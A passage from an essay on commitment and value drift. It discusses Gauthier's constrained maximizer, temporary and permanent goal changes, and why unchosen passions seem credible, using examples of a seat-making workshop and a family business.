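An agent might instead keep its goal and change how it makes decisions. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed that a rational person could be a "constrained maximizer", one of a group of people who keep agreements with each other even when breaking one would benefit them more. A profit-seeker with a similar rule about announcements could announce that he would make 6 seats and then make them. *Emotions as strategic signals* interprets Frank's theory as relying on Gauthier's idea, and calls the criticism of that idea "devastating". One objection is that once the rival has made 3 seats, someone who wants only profit has no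 reason left to make 6. The rule might still be credible if rivals could inspect it and see that the agent couldn't override it, as they perhaps could with software. It would then be hard to say whether the agent had a strict rule or a new final goal of keeping its word.

A temporary change of goal is enough when rivals care only about the near future. The other seat maker needs to predict this season's output, so he doesn't care whether the owner stops loving seats in December. Something outside her control would have to bring the old goal back, because while she loves seats she won't want to stop. An ally in a long war would need a more lasting change.

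An agent can use contracts, delegates and binding rules without changing its final goal, and after a temporary change it returns to that goal. But if it needs a permanent change, even a partial one, then fixed final goals are a disadvantage. If the grandfather acquires a taste for revenge to protect his family, he has a second final goal. He will take revenge at the family's expense whenever a dealer misjudges him and cheats anyway.

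### Chosen changes and drift

A permanent change still isn't value drift if the agent makes it to serve its old goal. An owner who decides to love seats, or to hire someone who does, can aim for a value of 3. Heirs whose goals drift are more likely to love chess. Those who do come to love seats may value them at 9, which would reduce the workshop's profit from 16 to 10 even if the rival knew this.

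Drift may have one real advantage, because people tend to believe a passion is sincere when nobody chose it. A rival who hears that the owner decided to love seats for business reasons will suspect a trick, as the paperclip-maker's allies did. He has less reason to doubt an heir who has stitched seats since she was six and has turned down better-paid work to keep doing it.

But her credibility lasts only as long as her values do. A customer who wants a supplier for the next forty years also has to consider her children, and if the family's goals drift, he can't tell what they will want. A family that can show it has kept the same purpose for a century, and has ways of passing it on, can credibly make promises for people who aren't born yet.
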